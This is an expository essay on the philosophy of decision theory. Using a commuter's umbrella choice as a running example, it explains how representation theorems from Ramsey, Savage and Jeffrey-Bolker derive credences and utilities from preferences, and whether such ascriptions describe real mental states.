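# Do agents have the credences and utilities by which we interpret them?

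## What it is to ascribe credences and utilities to an agent

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they do not know what will follow from each option. Its standard form describes an agent with two sets of numbers, credences and utilities. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually written as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A utility is a number that represents how strongly the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the outcome will follow. The agent maximises expected utility if no other option has a higher expected utility than the one it picks.

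Economists and philosophers ascribe credences and utilities to people who have never calculated an expected utility. For the ascription to be correct, it may be enough that a person makes the choices we would expect given those credences and utilities. Or it may require much more, perhaps even a quantity in her brain that represents the probability.

### The umbrella

A commuter about to leave the house has a credence of 0.3 that it will rain. An umbrella is a nuisance to carry but keeps her dry, so taking it has a utility of 6 for her whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains.

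| Option | Rain (credence 0.3) | Dry (credence 0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 6 = 6 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

Leaving it has an expected utility of 7 and taking it has an expected utility of 6, so she leaves it. With these utilities, she would leave it at any credence in rain below 0.4, where the two options tie.

She also prefers leaving the umbrella. *Betting against the Zen Monk* (Elliott 2019) distinguishes two senses of "preference". A preference can be a mental attitude, which a person has when she would rather the facts were one way than another, or it can be a disposition to choose one thing over another. The commuter can have the attitude of preferring a dry day to a wet one even though nobody will ever offer her that choice, whereas her dispositions to choose cover only what she could choose. Elliott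 thinks that the two usually go together and that we can mostly infer either from the other, but some of the positions below depend on which one a philosopher starts from.

The zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. If we double every utility in the table and add 5, leaving still has the higher expected utility, now by 19 to 17. A credence of 0.3 in rain is a degree of confidence that it will rain, not a belief that the probability of rain is 0.3. The commuter may think that the matter is already settled, so that the chance of rain is either 1 or 0, and simply not know which. Her credence in rain is then 0.3, although she thinks the chance of rain is not 0.3.

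### Four claims about the commuter

Someone who ascribes credences and utilities to an agent may be making any of four claims, each stronger than the one before.

- *As-if fit*: her choices match those of an expected-utility maximiser with a credence of 0.3 in rain and the utilities in the table. Nothing follows about her inside.
- *Possession*: she really has that credence and those utilities.
- *Realisation*: some state inside her plays the causal role that belongs to a credence of 0.3 in rain, and likewise for the utilities.
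- *Explicit encoding*: a variable inside her carries the value of the probability or of a utility, and the processing that ends in her choice uses it.

When we have only a few of an agent's choices to go on, many different credences fit them. The commuter's choice on one morning matches that of an expected utility maximiser with a credence of 0.3 in rain, but also that of one with a credence of 0.2 or 0.39. She cannot have all three credences at once, so matching a maximiser with a given credence is not enough for having that credence. More choices narrow the range of credences that fit. The mathematical results that narrow it furthest are representation theorems, which show that an agent whose preferences meet stated conditions can be described as maximising expected utility for some probability function and some utility function. But a theorist can accept such a description and claim only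 that the agent behaves as if she had those credences and utilities. According to Elliott, many economists who equate credences with betting behaviour do so to give the word "credence" a clear enough meaning for their purposes, and are not offering a theory of the mind.

A proof that preferences, credences and utilities fit together numerically does not show which of them, if any, is more basic. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, draws a comparison with a theory that measures momentum, mass and velocity together, with momentum depending on the other two. Nobody concludes from such a theory that mass is nothing over and above momentum.

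In 1993 the philosopher Patrick Maher asserted that people have credences and utilities without making any claim about their inner states. In the passage that Elliott quotes, Maher says that ascribing probabilities and utilities to a person is a way of interpreting her preferences, and that the ascription is correct if it belongs to an interpretation that makes good enough sense of them and better sense than any rival. On this view, if all her preferences maximise expected utility relative to some pair of probability and utility functions, those functions are hers. Suppose that the commuter's preferences about umbrellas, picnics, washing lines and bets on the weather all fit a credence of 0.3 in rain, but that they come from separate habits, picked up one at a time, which happen to cohere. By Maher's test she has that credence, even though no single state in her functions as an opinion about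 rain.

Maher took perfect fit to be sufficient for possessing credences and utilities, but not necessary. Leonard Savage and Frank Ramsey, who proved two of the classic representation theorems, also allowed that people whose preferences violate the theorems' conditions still have degrees of belief. Possession therefore requires more than as-if fit in one respect and less in another. A commuter may have a credence of 0.3 in rain even if her choices match it only roughly, because she dithers or one morning takes an umbrella against her own estimate of the odds.

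Realisation is easiest to see in a machine. In the 2019 paper, Elliott imagines a robot, Robo, designed to follow a decision theory much like the one above. Its head contains two compartments, labelled "bel" and "des". Each can be in many different states, and in normal conditions the two states together determine Robo's preferences. Quite different pairs of states often produce the same preferences, so Robo's present behaviour does not show what either compartment is doing. To find out, an interpreter can hold one compartment fixed, run through the settings of the other, and map the preferences that result.

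Suppose Robo faces the commuter's problem, and the observers have already worked out the "des" settings, which Elliott's full procedure does by the same method. They keep the "bel" state fixed and change "des" so that taking the umbrella is worth 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, while leaving it is always worth 10 if it's dry and 0 if it rains. If Robo leaves the umbrella whenever taking it is worth less than 7, and takes it whenever taking it is worth more, then this "bel" state plays the role of a credence of 0.3 in rain. If the switch came at 5, the state would play the role of a credence of 0.5. The state is identified by its contribution to Robo's choices across all these settings, most of which Robo will never be in.

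Robo can pass this test without explicitly encoding anything. Elliott's method matches a whole state of the compartment with a whole set of credences. It does not require any part of the compartment to be about rain, or anything in it to increase as rain becomes more likely. Each state could have the right effects even if the states had no systematic relation to one another, like the wirings of unrelated circuits.

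Explicit encoding would be a further discovery, but it does not require written numerals. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, whom Elliott quotes, observe that there is nothing "0.69-ish" about a degree of confidence, and that 69 or 732.6 would represent it just as well in a suitably arranged system. Body weight has no numbers attached to it either. A column of mercury carries the temperature without digits, and an electrical signal in Robo that rose and fell with the probability of rain could carry a credence in the same way. The second half of the definition also requires that the information be used in reaching a choice. If the commuter has a bad knee that aches before rain, the ache carries information about the weather, but it encodes no credence of hers unless something on the way to her choice uses it.

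Elliott admits that the observers find states in Robo that exactly fit the theory because such states are built into the example. No known decision theory captures everything that goes into a human choice, and in a human brain he would expect, at most, states that fit closely enough.

### What possession requires

Maher holds that the commuter has a credence of 0.3, and does not merely behave as if she had one, because he thinks that having a credence consists in being correctly interpretable as having it. His view shows that the dispute is not between people who think credences are real and people who think they are a useful pretence.

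The words "realist" and "anti-realist" do not help much either. Elliott counts a view as realist if objective facts about the agent make an ascription correct, and as anti-realist if its correctness depends on who is ascribing. By that test, behaviourists are realists, even though they take beliefs to be patterns of behaviour and posit no inner states, while interpretationists can be either. The remaining disagreement is over whether possession requires realisation and, if so, by what sort of inner state. Four positions come up repeatedly.

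Constructivism is the view that preferences are basic and that probabilities and utilities only summarise their pattern. The clearest example for probability is Bruno de Finetti's betting interpretation of 1937, on which a credence of 0.3 in rain is a willingness to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if it rains. A constructivist can accept that an agent has this credence, but cannot also say that it causes the pattern of preferences it summarises.

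Interpretationism (also called "interpretivism") is the view that to have a belief or desire is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Its most influential proponents are Daniel Dennett, who treats beliefs as patterns that make behaviour predictable, and David Lewis, who looks for the best overall scheme for interpreting an agent's states. Maher also holds the view, and he starts from preferences. Interpretationism differs from constructivism because a good interpretation may have to fit more than the agent's preferences, such as the agent's evidence. It also need not start from preferences. Konek has proposed an "epistemic interpretivism" that starts from comparative beliefs, such as the belief that rain is less likely than a dry day.

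Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, not by what it is made of. Dark clouds and bad forecasts, for example, strengthen a credence in rain, which together with a dislike of getting wet leads people to carry umbrellas. Elliott defends a functionalism of this kind that gives a special place to effects on preference, and he sketches it in the Robo story. On this view, an agent has credences and utilities only if some state realises them, but any state with the right causal role does so. Philosophers who explain belief by inner representations also require an internal item that represents what the belief is about.

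Realism about credences is the view that credences are psychological states that help cause preferences and are not reducible to them. This view is narrower than realism in Elliott's broad sense, and a functionalist can hold it too. Philosophers usually trace it to Ramsey, who in 1926 called the degree of a belief "a causal property of it". He described this property only vaguely, as a person's readiness to act on the belief.

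The umbrella example lets us put a number on that vague phrase. Leaving the umbrella is a bet on a dry day, with a prize worth 10 and a loss that leaves the commuter at 0. The bet's utility to her is 7, seven tenths of the way from the worse outcome to the better, and her credence that the day will be dry is 0.7. The more strongly she believes the day will be dry, the closer the bet's value is to the prize's. Ramsey said that his method amounts roughly to defining a degree of belief by the odds at which a person would bet, which sounds like constructivism. Elliott argues that this reading misses Ramsey's point. Ramsey used causal language throughout the essay and offered the rule of expected utility as a law of psychology, on which belief causes the readiness to bet. Elliott denies that the betting relation is a good definition of credence, since it has counterexamples, but he thinks it gets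 something fundamental right about how belief and preference are connected.

This is a persuasive reading of the 1926 essay, but it is less clear whether it was Ramsey's settled opinion. According to the Cambridge archive's description of the manuscript, his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* replaced the psychological reading of subjective probability with one on which it is a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. This later reading is much further from a claim about what goes on in anyone's head.

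Hájek and Lin (2017) report in *A Tale of Two Epistemologies?* that many Bayesians today (philosophers who study rational belief by means of credences) also do not think that we literally have credences, and treat them as theoretical posits of an idealised model. They give no count, and they make the remark while deliberately playing up the gap between Bayesian and traditional theories of knowledge. Terence Horgan, whom they quote, goes much further and likens Bayesian epistemology to alchemy and phlogiston theory, on the ground that it is not about any real phenomena.

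The reason Hájek and Lin give for the milder view is that credences are supposed to be exact real numbers, and our confidence does not seem to be exact. But they grant that people are more confident of some things than of others, so the Bayesians they describe deny only that a person has a credence of exactly 0.3. Elliott, who assumes that ordinary people do have degrees of belief, is willing to replace the exact numbers with intervals or a few whole numbers. If the commuter's confidence in rain can be narrowed only to a range of 0.25 to 0.35, she still leaves the umbrella at home, because every value in that range is below 0.4. One can still ask whether she really has that vaguer degree of belief, and whether anything inside her realises it.

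## How a representation theorem derives probabilities and utilities from preferences

In the umbrella example, we started from the commuter's credence and utilities and worked out what she would do. A representation theorem instead derives her credences and utilities from her preferences. This is hard because a preference between two risky options depends on both her credences and her utilities. If she leaves the umbrella at home, she may be confident of a dry day or she may hardly mind getting wet, and we cannot tell which from that one choice.

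In his 1926 essay, Frank Ramsey measured utilities first and then used them to measure credences. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived credences first and then utilities. Richard Jeffrey's theory, whose representation theorem the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s, needs fewer kinds of preference than either, but it doesn't fully separate credences from utilities.

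### Ramsey: utilities first

Ramsey starts with a person's ranking of outcomes and of gambles of the form "A if p, B if not", where A and B are outcomes and p is a proposition. He assumes that she values such a gamble at its expected utility. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, points out that Ramsey needs this assumption to hold only when she compares options consciously and reflectively, not, say, when she is drunk or distressed.

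The first step is to find a proposition p that she believes to degree 1/2. Suppose she prefers A to B, yet does not care whether she gets "A if p, B if not" or "B if p, A if not". If x is her credence in p and u gives her utilities, her indifference means that

x·u(A) + (1 − x)·u(B) = x·u(B) + (1 − x)·u(A),

which rearranges to (2x − 1)(u(A) − u(B)) = 0. She prefers A to B, so u(A) and u(B) differ, and x must be 1/2. We have found one of her credences without knowing any of her utilities.

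The argument fails if the truth of p affects how much she wants A or B. Suppose p is rain, A is a picnic and B is an afternoon at the cinema. She may much prefer "cinema if it rains, picnic if not" to the reverse because rain spoils picnics, even though she thinks rain is as likely as not. Ramsey therefore restricts this step to *ethically neutral* propositions, whose truth or falsity makes no difference to how much she wants any outcome. A natural candidate is the proposition that a coin will land heads.

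Now let p be an ethically neutral proposition that she believes to degree 1/2. The two outcomes of a gamble on p then have equal weight, so she is indifferent between "A if p, D if not" and "B if p, C if not" exactly when u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), or equivalently, when u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). We can therefore tell from her preferences among gambles when two differences in utility are equal, which we could not tell from her ranking of the outcomes alone.

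Ramsey can now build a scale. The zero and unit are arbitrary, so let B be worth 0 and A be worth 10. An outcome M is worth 5 if she is indifferent between M for certain and "A if p, B if not". The outcome halfway between M and B is worth 2.5, the one halfway between that and M is worth 3.75, and we can place any outcome between B and A as precisely as we like by repeated halving. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, extends the scale beyond A and B in the same way, so an outcome is worth 20 if A lies halfway between it and B.

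With the utilities in hand, Ramsey can measure her credence in any proposition, neutral or not. Let p now be rain, let A be an outcome that includes rain and let B be one that includes a dry day. Since A and B already include the weather, whatever she feels about rain is already part of their utilities. Find an outcome C such that she is indifferent between C for certain and "A if p, B if not". If x is her credence in rain, then u(C) = x·u(A) + (1 − x)·u(B), and so

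x = (u(C) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(B)).

If C is worth 3, A is worth 10 and B is worth 0, her credence in rain is (3 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.3. Her credence doesn't depend on the scale we choose. If we double every utility and add 5, the outcomes are worth 11, 25 and 5, and the ratio is 6/20, which is still 0.3. Her preferences therefore determine a unique set of credences, and determine her utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

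Ramsey listed eight axioms under which he thought the utility scale exists. The most distinctive is the first, that there is at least one ethically neutral proposition of probability 1/2. Others make gaps in utility behave like differences between numbers. For example, if the gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D, which equals the gap between E and F, then the first gap must equal the last. Ramsey also assumed that there is a third outcome halfway between any two, which implies infinitely many outcomes. He named an "Archimedean" axiom without stating it; it presumably rules out outcomes that are infinitely better than others. He only sketched the proof, but Bradley fills in the argument for the utility scale with a theory of measurement that goes back to the mathematician Otto Hölder.

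The formula for credence also assumes that for every gamble there is some outcome the commuter finds exactly as good, and that the ratio is the same whichever suitable outcomes we use. If one set of outcomes gave her a credence of 0.3 in rain and another gave her 0.4, the definition would not give her any credence in rain.

It is not obvious that ethically neutral propositions exist. Jordan Howard Sobel did not care whether Dan Quayle had an even number of hairs on his head, but he would care in a world where he had bet on it. Elliott replies that Ramsey compares worlds that differ only in the hair, so any bets pay the same in both. But to explain what it means for worlds to differ only in the hair, Ramsey relied on logical atomism, the doctrine that every world is built from atomic facts that can vary independently, and few philosophers now accept it. Elliott proves new theorems in Ramsey's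 style that avoid any problematic appeal to neutral propositions. Bradley is less troubled because some propositions are at least very nearly neutral, which he thinks is good enough for such an idealised theory.

Jeffrey also worried that offering the gambles would change the beliefs they were meant to measure. Ramsey imagined persuading the subject that we have the power of the Almighty and can deliver any outcome on any condition, but someone who came to believe that we could make tomorrow's weather depend on a coin would already have changed her beliefs. Bradley proposes that we stop offering the gambles and simply ask her which she would prefer if they were reliable. This seems to me the best way to save the method, but it changes what the theorem starts from. Her answers come from reflecting on her own preferences, so the input is preference as a mental attitude, which an observer who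 had only her behaviour to go on could not use.

### Savage: probabilities first

Savage separates the states of the world, which the agent is uncertain about, from the consequences, which are what she cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Suppose the commuter recognises two states, rain and dry, and three consequences: staying dry with her hands free, staying dry but carrying an umbrella, and getting soaked. There are then 3 × 3 = 9 acts. Only two are real options. Taking the umbrella means carrying it in both states, and leaving it means getting soaked if it rains and having her hands free if it doesn't.

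Savage requires the commuter to rank all nine acts, including one that leaves her soaked if the day is dry and comfortable if it rains. Three of the nine are *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. Taking the umbrella is one, and getting soaked whatever the weather is another. Constant acts are necessary because preferences in Savage's theory hold between acts, not consequences. To say that the commuter prefers having her hands free to getting soaked is to say that she prefers the constant act with the first consequence to the constant act with the second.

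Once we know how she ranks the consequences, we can infer from her preferences between bets which events she thinks likelier. If she prefers consequence α to consequence β, we can offer her a choice between two bets. One gives her α if event E happens and β otherwise, and the other gives her α if event F happens and β otherwise. The prizes are the same, so if she prefers the first bet, she presumably thinks E likelier than F. Savage defines E as at least as likely as F for her if, for every α that she prefers to β, she finds the bet on E at least as good as the bet on F. His fourth postulate says that the choice of prizes never changes which event counts as likelier. Another of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, says that if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event happens, her preference between them should depend only on what they yield when it doesn't. Bradley thinks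 that this principle, unlike Ramsey's axioms about gaps in utility, is plausible even to someone who has no opinion about expected utility.

A ranking by likelihood does not always fix the numbers. If all we know is that the commuter thinks a dry day likelier than rain, her credence in rain could be anything below 0.5. But suppose she also ranks bets on a lottery with 1,000 tickets, which she considers equally likely to win. If she would rather bet on rain than on 299 of the tickets, and would rather bet on 301 of them than on rain, her credence in rain lies between 0.299 and 0.301. A larger lottery would narrow the range further. Savage's postulates require infinitely many states, and together they ensure that exactly one probability function agrees with her ranking. In favourable cases, a few states can be enough. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives an example with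 four states, where the first is as likely as the other three together and those three are equally likely, so the probabilities must be 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

The theorem derives the utilities last. We assign 10 to having her hands free and 0 to getting soaked. If she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and a bet that leaves her hands free with probability 0.6 and soaks her with probability 0.4, carrying the umbrella is worth 6. As in Ramsey's construction, the probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

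Much of this depends on being able to pair any consequence with any state. Bradley observes that hot chocolate can be delightful on a cold evening and sickly in summer heat, but Savage gives each consequence the same utility in every state. We could make the consequences more specific, so that "hot chocolate on a cold evening" is one of them. But then the corresponding constant act provides this consequence even in states where the evening is hot, and it is difficult to see what it would be to prefer that act. If we instead let utilities vary with the state, the probability function is no longer unique, because we can offset a change in a state's probability by changing the utilities in that state.

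Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, adds that it is hard to find anything whose value to us does not depend on our credences. One of Savage's examples of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. But how much a person wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp, and how bad cramp would be depends on how likely she thinks she is to drown. Broome allows that complete possible worlds might serve as consequences, so he doesn't think the objection is conclusive. Jeffrey's theory avoids the objection by not dividing the objects of preference into acts and consequences.

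### Jeffrey and Bolker: one ranking of propositions

In Jeffrey's theory, preferences, probabilities and utilities all attach to propositions, such as "I have a swim with friends". A proposition's utility is the average of the utilities of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = (P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

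For example, if a swim without cramp is worth 10, a swim with cramp is worth −10, and the swimmer's credence that she will get cramp if she swims is 0.1, then the swim is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8.

In Jeffrey's theory, the agent never has to consider a gamble that attaches arbitrary prizes to arbitrary events. When she ranks "A or B", A and B keep the probabilities she actually gives them. Jeffrey regarded this as his theory's main advantage, because the agent doesn't have to imagine, for example, that a coin toss determines the weather.

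Bolker's theorem assumes that the agent's ranking of propositions, excluding the impossible one, is complete, transitive and, in a technical sense, continuous. It also assumes two further axioms.

- *Averaging*: if A and B are incompatible, "A or B" lies between them in the ranking. If she prefers A to B, she prefers A to "A or B" and prefers "A or B" to B.
- *Impartiality*: this concerns a test of equal probability. Suppose A and B are incompatible and equally good, and C is incompatible with both and better than either. If she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then A and B must be equally probable, since the less probable of the two would have pulled the average down less. The axiom says that the test has the same result whichever C we use, as long as C is not exactly as good as A and B.

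Broome finds the impartiality axiom unsatisfactory because it makes sense only to someone already thinking of weighted averages, though he thinks Savage's fourth postulate is no better. But the theorem needs the axiom. Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that the averaging axiom alone permits rankings too general to come from a probability and a utility in the usual way. The theorem also requires the set of propositions to be *atomless*, which means that any proposition that could be true can be divided endlessly into more specific ones. The swim, for example, divides into swims with and without cramp, and each of these divides further. The set therefore contains no proposition so specific that only one possible world fits it.

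If all this holds, there are a probability function P and a utility function U, related by the averaging formula, such that she prefers A to B exactly when U(A) is greater than U(B). But many pairs of functions fit the same ranking, and which of two propositions is more probable can depend on the pair chosen.

Suppose there are just three worlds, in which the day is sunny, overcast or stormy. One interpreter gives the commuter credences of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 in these worlds and utilities of 1, −0.6 and −1. A second gives her credences of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05 and utilities of 2/3, −6/7 and −2. The table lists every proposition that could be true, from best to worst.

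| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Sunny or stormy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Sunny or overcast | 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.95 | 0.105 |
| Sunny, overcast or stormy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overcast | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.35 | −0.86 |
| Overcast or stormy | 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Stormy | 0.1 | −1 | 0.05 | −2 |

The utilities in both columns decrease from top to bottom, so the two interpreters agree about all her preferences. But the first says she thinks an overcast day is more likely than a sunny one, and the second says she thinks a sunny day is more likely.

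The second interpreter describes her as more optimistic but less pleased by good news. Both interpreters assign each world the same product of probability and utility: 0.4 for the sunny world, −0.3 for the overcast one and −0.1 for the stormy one. Her ranking depends on the quotients we get when we divide these products by the probabilities. The second interpreter changes the probabilities in a way that keeps the quotients in the same order.

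Bolker's uniqueness theorem describes all the changes of this kind. Broome states it with numbers a, b, c and d, which turn one pair of functions into another:

P′(A) = P(A)·(c·U(A) + d)

U′(A) = (a·U(A) + b) / (c·U(A) + d)

The new pair represents the same preferences if three conditions hold. First, ad − bc must be greater than 0, which keeps the ranking the right way up. Second, c·U(T) + d must equal 1, where T is the proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probability of T is also 1. Third, c·U(A) + d must be greater than 0 for every A in the ranking, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. For an atomless set of propositions, these are the only pairs that represent the preferences. In the weather example U(T) is 0, so d must be 1, and the second interpreter has used a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5. Any c between −1 and 1 would have served, so her ranking is compatible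 with any credence in a sunny day above 0 and below 0.8. (Three worlds illustrate the transformation but don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and a ranking of only seven propositions fits other pairs as well.)

The formula for P′ also shows that the preferences fix the relative probabilities of equally good propositions. The transformation multiplies the probabilities of two such propositions by the same factor, so every interpreter agrees about which is likelier and by what ratio. Interpreters disagree only about the relative probabilities of propositions that differ in value, such as the sunny and overcast days.

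If the commuter could bet on either a sunny day or an overcast one for the same prize, her choice would decide between the two interpreters, since the first expects her to bet on overcast and the second on sunny. Ramsey and Savage assume that she has preferences about such bets, but Jeffrey does not. According to Broome, Bolker and Jeffrey themselves gave this as the reason their theory determines probabilities less tightly than the others do. The uniqueness of the probabilities in the other theorems depends on preferences about arrangements that may be causally impossible.

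Preferences about propositions are enough to fix an agent's probabilities in one case, when her utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Any c other than 0 would then make c·U(A) + d negative for some A, so c must be 0, d must be 1, and the probabilities cannot change. It isn't clear what such an agent would be like. Jeffrey found a condition on preferences that is necessary and sufficient for unlimited utilities, but Broome calls it "intuitively opaque". James Joyce (1999) added a second input, the agent's ranking of propositions by how confident she is of them. His conditions on that ranking guarantee a unique probability function, but his theorem doesn't derive credences from preferences alone.

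*The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), a doctoral dissertation, interprets the looseness in Jeffrey's theory as a formal statement of the general problem that an agent's observed behaviour does not determine what she believes and desires. This problem matters a great deal to Lewis and Donald Davidson, who both drew on Bolker's theorem to argue that physical facts determine what people believe and desire.

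Preferences in Jeffrey's theory may also differ from dispositions to choose. Broome uses an example in which a woman and her twin must each act nice or nasty without knowing what the other will do. She gets 5 if both are nice, 1 if both are nasty, 7 if only she is nasty and 0 if only she is nice. Suppose she cares only about her own payoff and has a credence of 0.9 that her twin will do whatever she does. Then acting nice has a utility of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty has a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. She would be glad to learn that she was going to act nice. But her action has no effect on her twin's, and whatever her twin does, she gets more by being nasty. Most people conclude that she should be nasty. Broome suggests reading Jeffrey's theory as a theory of what is better for her, rather than of what she should do. On that reading, an interpreter who recorded only her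 choices would not learn the ranking that Bolker's theorem applies to.

### What the theorems prove about an agent

Savage proved that *if* an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, then there are a probability function p and a utility function u such that, for any acts f and g, she finds f at least as good as g if and only if the expected utility of f, calculated from p and u, is at least as great as that of g. He also proved that if p′ and u′ represent her preferences in the same way, then p′ is identical to p, and u′ differs from u only in its zero and unit. In Jeffrey's theory, p′ and u′ can differ from p and u by any of the wider family of transformations.

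The second part applies only to functions that we combine by the expected-utility rule. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* stresses that even when p is unique in this sense, other functions, combined by other rules, generate exactly the same preferences. Neither part mentions beliefs, desires or any other inner state of the agent.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, though it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, receives a blow to the head that gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do it, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her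 safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg agree that the case would be impossible if no one with those preferences could really have Moriarty's beliefs and desires, but they point out that this is an additional assumption about how mental states are related to preferences, not part of the theorem.

Even to conclude that the commuter behaves as if she had a certain probability function and utility function, we need the premise that her preferences satisfy the axioms. This is an empirical claim about a great many preferences, most of which she will never act on, so her actual choices could at best be consistent with it.

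To conclude that the commuter has those credences and utilities, we need a premise that connects the functions in the theorem with her mind. One candidate is Maher's view that an agent has the credences and utilities that perfectly fit her preferences, provided we can also say why the expected-utility rule is the right one to use in interpreting her. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* describes a weaker premise, which suits someone who thinks that confidence is a psychological state in its own right. It treats Savage's definition of "likelier" as a claim about human psychology, that people are more confident of E than of F when they would rather bet on E. If that is true of the commuter, Savage's probability function is the only one that ranks events in the same order as her confidence does. But we need evidence from outside the theorem that the claim is true of her.

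A conclusion about realisation requires the causal premise that one of her states functions as her opinions, another functions as her desires, and the two together produce her preferences in roughly the way expected utility theory describes. Ramsey assumed something close to this from the outset. He knew the theory was not strictly true, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is false but still useful. Bradley defends him against the charge of assuming what he needed to prove, arguing that Ramsey was showing how to measure credences if the theory is roughly right. That seems fair, but if we interpret the 0.3 as the strength of an inner state, we are relying on Ramsey's psychology as well as his mathematics. The same calculation would also give a credence of 0.3 to the commuter whose preferences come from separate habits.

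No premise about preferences could establish explicit encoding. Two robots could have identical preferences even if one calculates expected utilities from stored probabilities and the other looks up each preference in a list prepared in advance. Any theorem that takes only preferences as input must give the same result for both, so we would have to examine their processing to find out which one uses a probability.

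## When different numbers describe the same state of mind

Savage's theorem gives the commuter a single probability function, but only if we combine it with her utilities by the expected-utility rule. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that if we may also change the rule, her preferences fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Some of these alternatives seem to express the same opinion in different numbers, while others attribute a different opinion to her. Realists about credences need to say which are which. Otherwise it is unclear what they mean by claiming that her credence of 0.3 in rain is psychologically real.

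### Zynda's alternative to probabilities

Suppose an interpreter takes each of the commuter's credences, multiplies it by 9 and adds 1. If p is her original probability function, the new function is b = 9p + 1, so b is 3.7 for rain and 7.3 for a dry day. He also changes the rule for valuing options. Instead of multiplying each utility by a probability, he multiplies it by b − 1, and then adds up the results as before:

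- Taking the umbrella: (3.7 − 1) × 6 + (7.3 − 1) × 6 = 16.2 + 37.8 = 54
- Leaving it: (3.7 − 1) × 0 + (7.3 − 1) × 10 = 0 + 63 = 63

He therefore expects her to leave the umbrella, just as we did. We will agree with him about every other choice too. Since b − 1 is always 9p, the new value of any option is nine times its expected utility, which leaves the order of the options unchanged.

But b is not a probability function. It gives 10 to a proposition that is certain and 1 to one that is impossible, where a probability function gives 1 and 0. It also isn't additive, whereas the probability that one of two incompatible things will happen is the sum of their probabilities. The values of b for "rain" and "dry" are 3.7 and 7.3, which add up to 11, but its value for "rain or dry" is 10. To get the right answer, we have to subtract 1 from the sum.

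This matters for a well-known argument for *probabilism*, the view that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability. Its premises are that rational preferences satisfy the axioms of a representation theorem, and that anyone whose preferences satisfy them has the probabilities the theorem delivers. The conclusion is that rational people have probabilistic credences. Zynda objects that the same preferences are consistent with b, unless we simply assume the expected-utility framework.

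The obvious reply is that b is only p on another scale. We also convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying and adding, and the two readings describe the same temperature. This reply is plausible for b but much less plausible for some other alternatives.

### Rivals that change what she believes

Another interpreter keeps the expected-utility rule but claims that the commuter has a credence of 0.6 in rain. To make up for this, he lets the utility of a consequence depend on the weather, multiplying all her utilities by 0.5 if it rains and by 1.75 if it is dry.

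| Option | Rain (credence 0.6) | Dry (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 3 | 10.5 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10.5 = 6 |
| Leave it | 0 | 17.5 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 17.5 = 7 |

The factors are 0.3/0.6 and 0.7/0.4, which cancel the change in her credences. The same method works for any credence in rain above 0 and below 1. If the interpreter prefers 0.99, he multiplies her utilities by about 0.3 in rain and by 70 on a dry day.

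This state-dependent rival is more troubling than Zynda's. Someone who uses b still agrees that the commuter is more confident of a dry day than of rain, and we can turn each of his numbers back into one of ours by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9. The state-dependent interpreter claims instead that she expects rain. The credences he assigns her obey the laws of probability and he uses the ordinary rule, so we can't dismiss his interpretation as a strange notation. He also describes a possible person, who thinks it will probably rain but leaves her umbrella at home because her comfort matters much more to her on a dry day than on a wet one.

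We can't settle the matter by offering her bets. Suppose she can bet on rain or on a dry day, for a prize that we say is worth 10 to her either way, and she bets on a dry day. We say that this bet is worth 7 to her and the bet on rain is worth 3. The state-dependent interpreter says that the prize is worth 17.5 to her on a dry day but only 5 in rain, so the bets are still worth 0.4 × 17.5 = 7 and 0.6 × 5 = 3. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane discussed the problem in *When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief* (1990).

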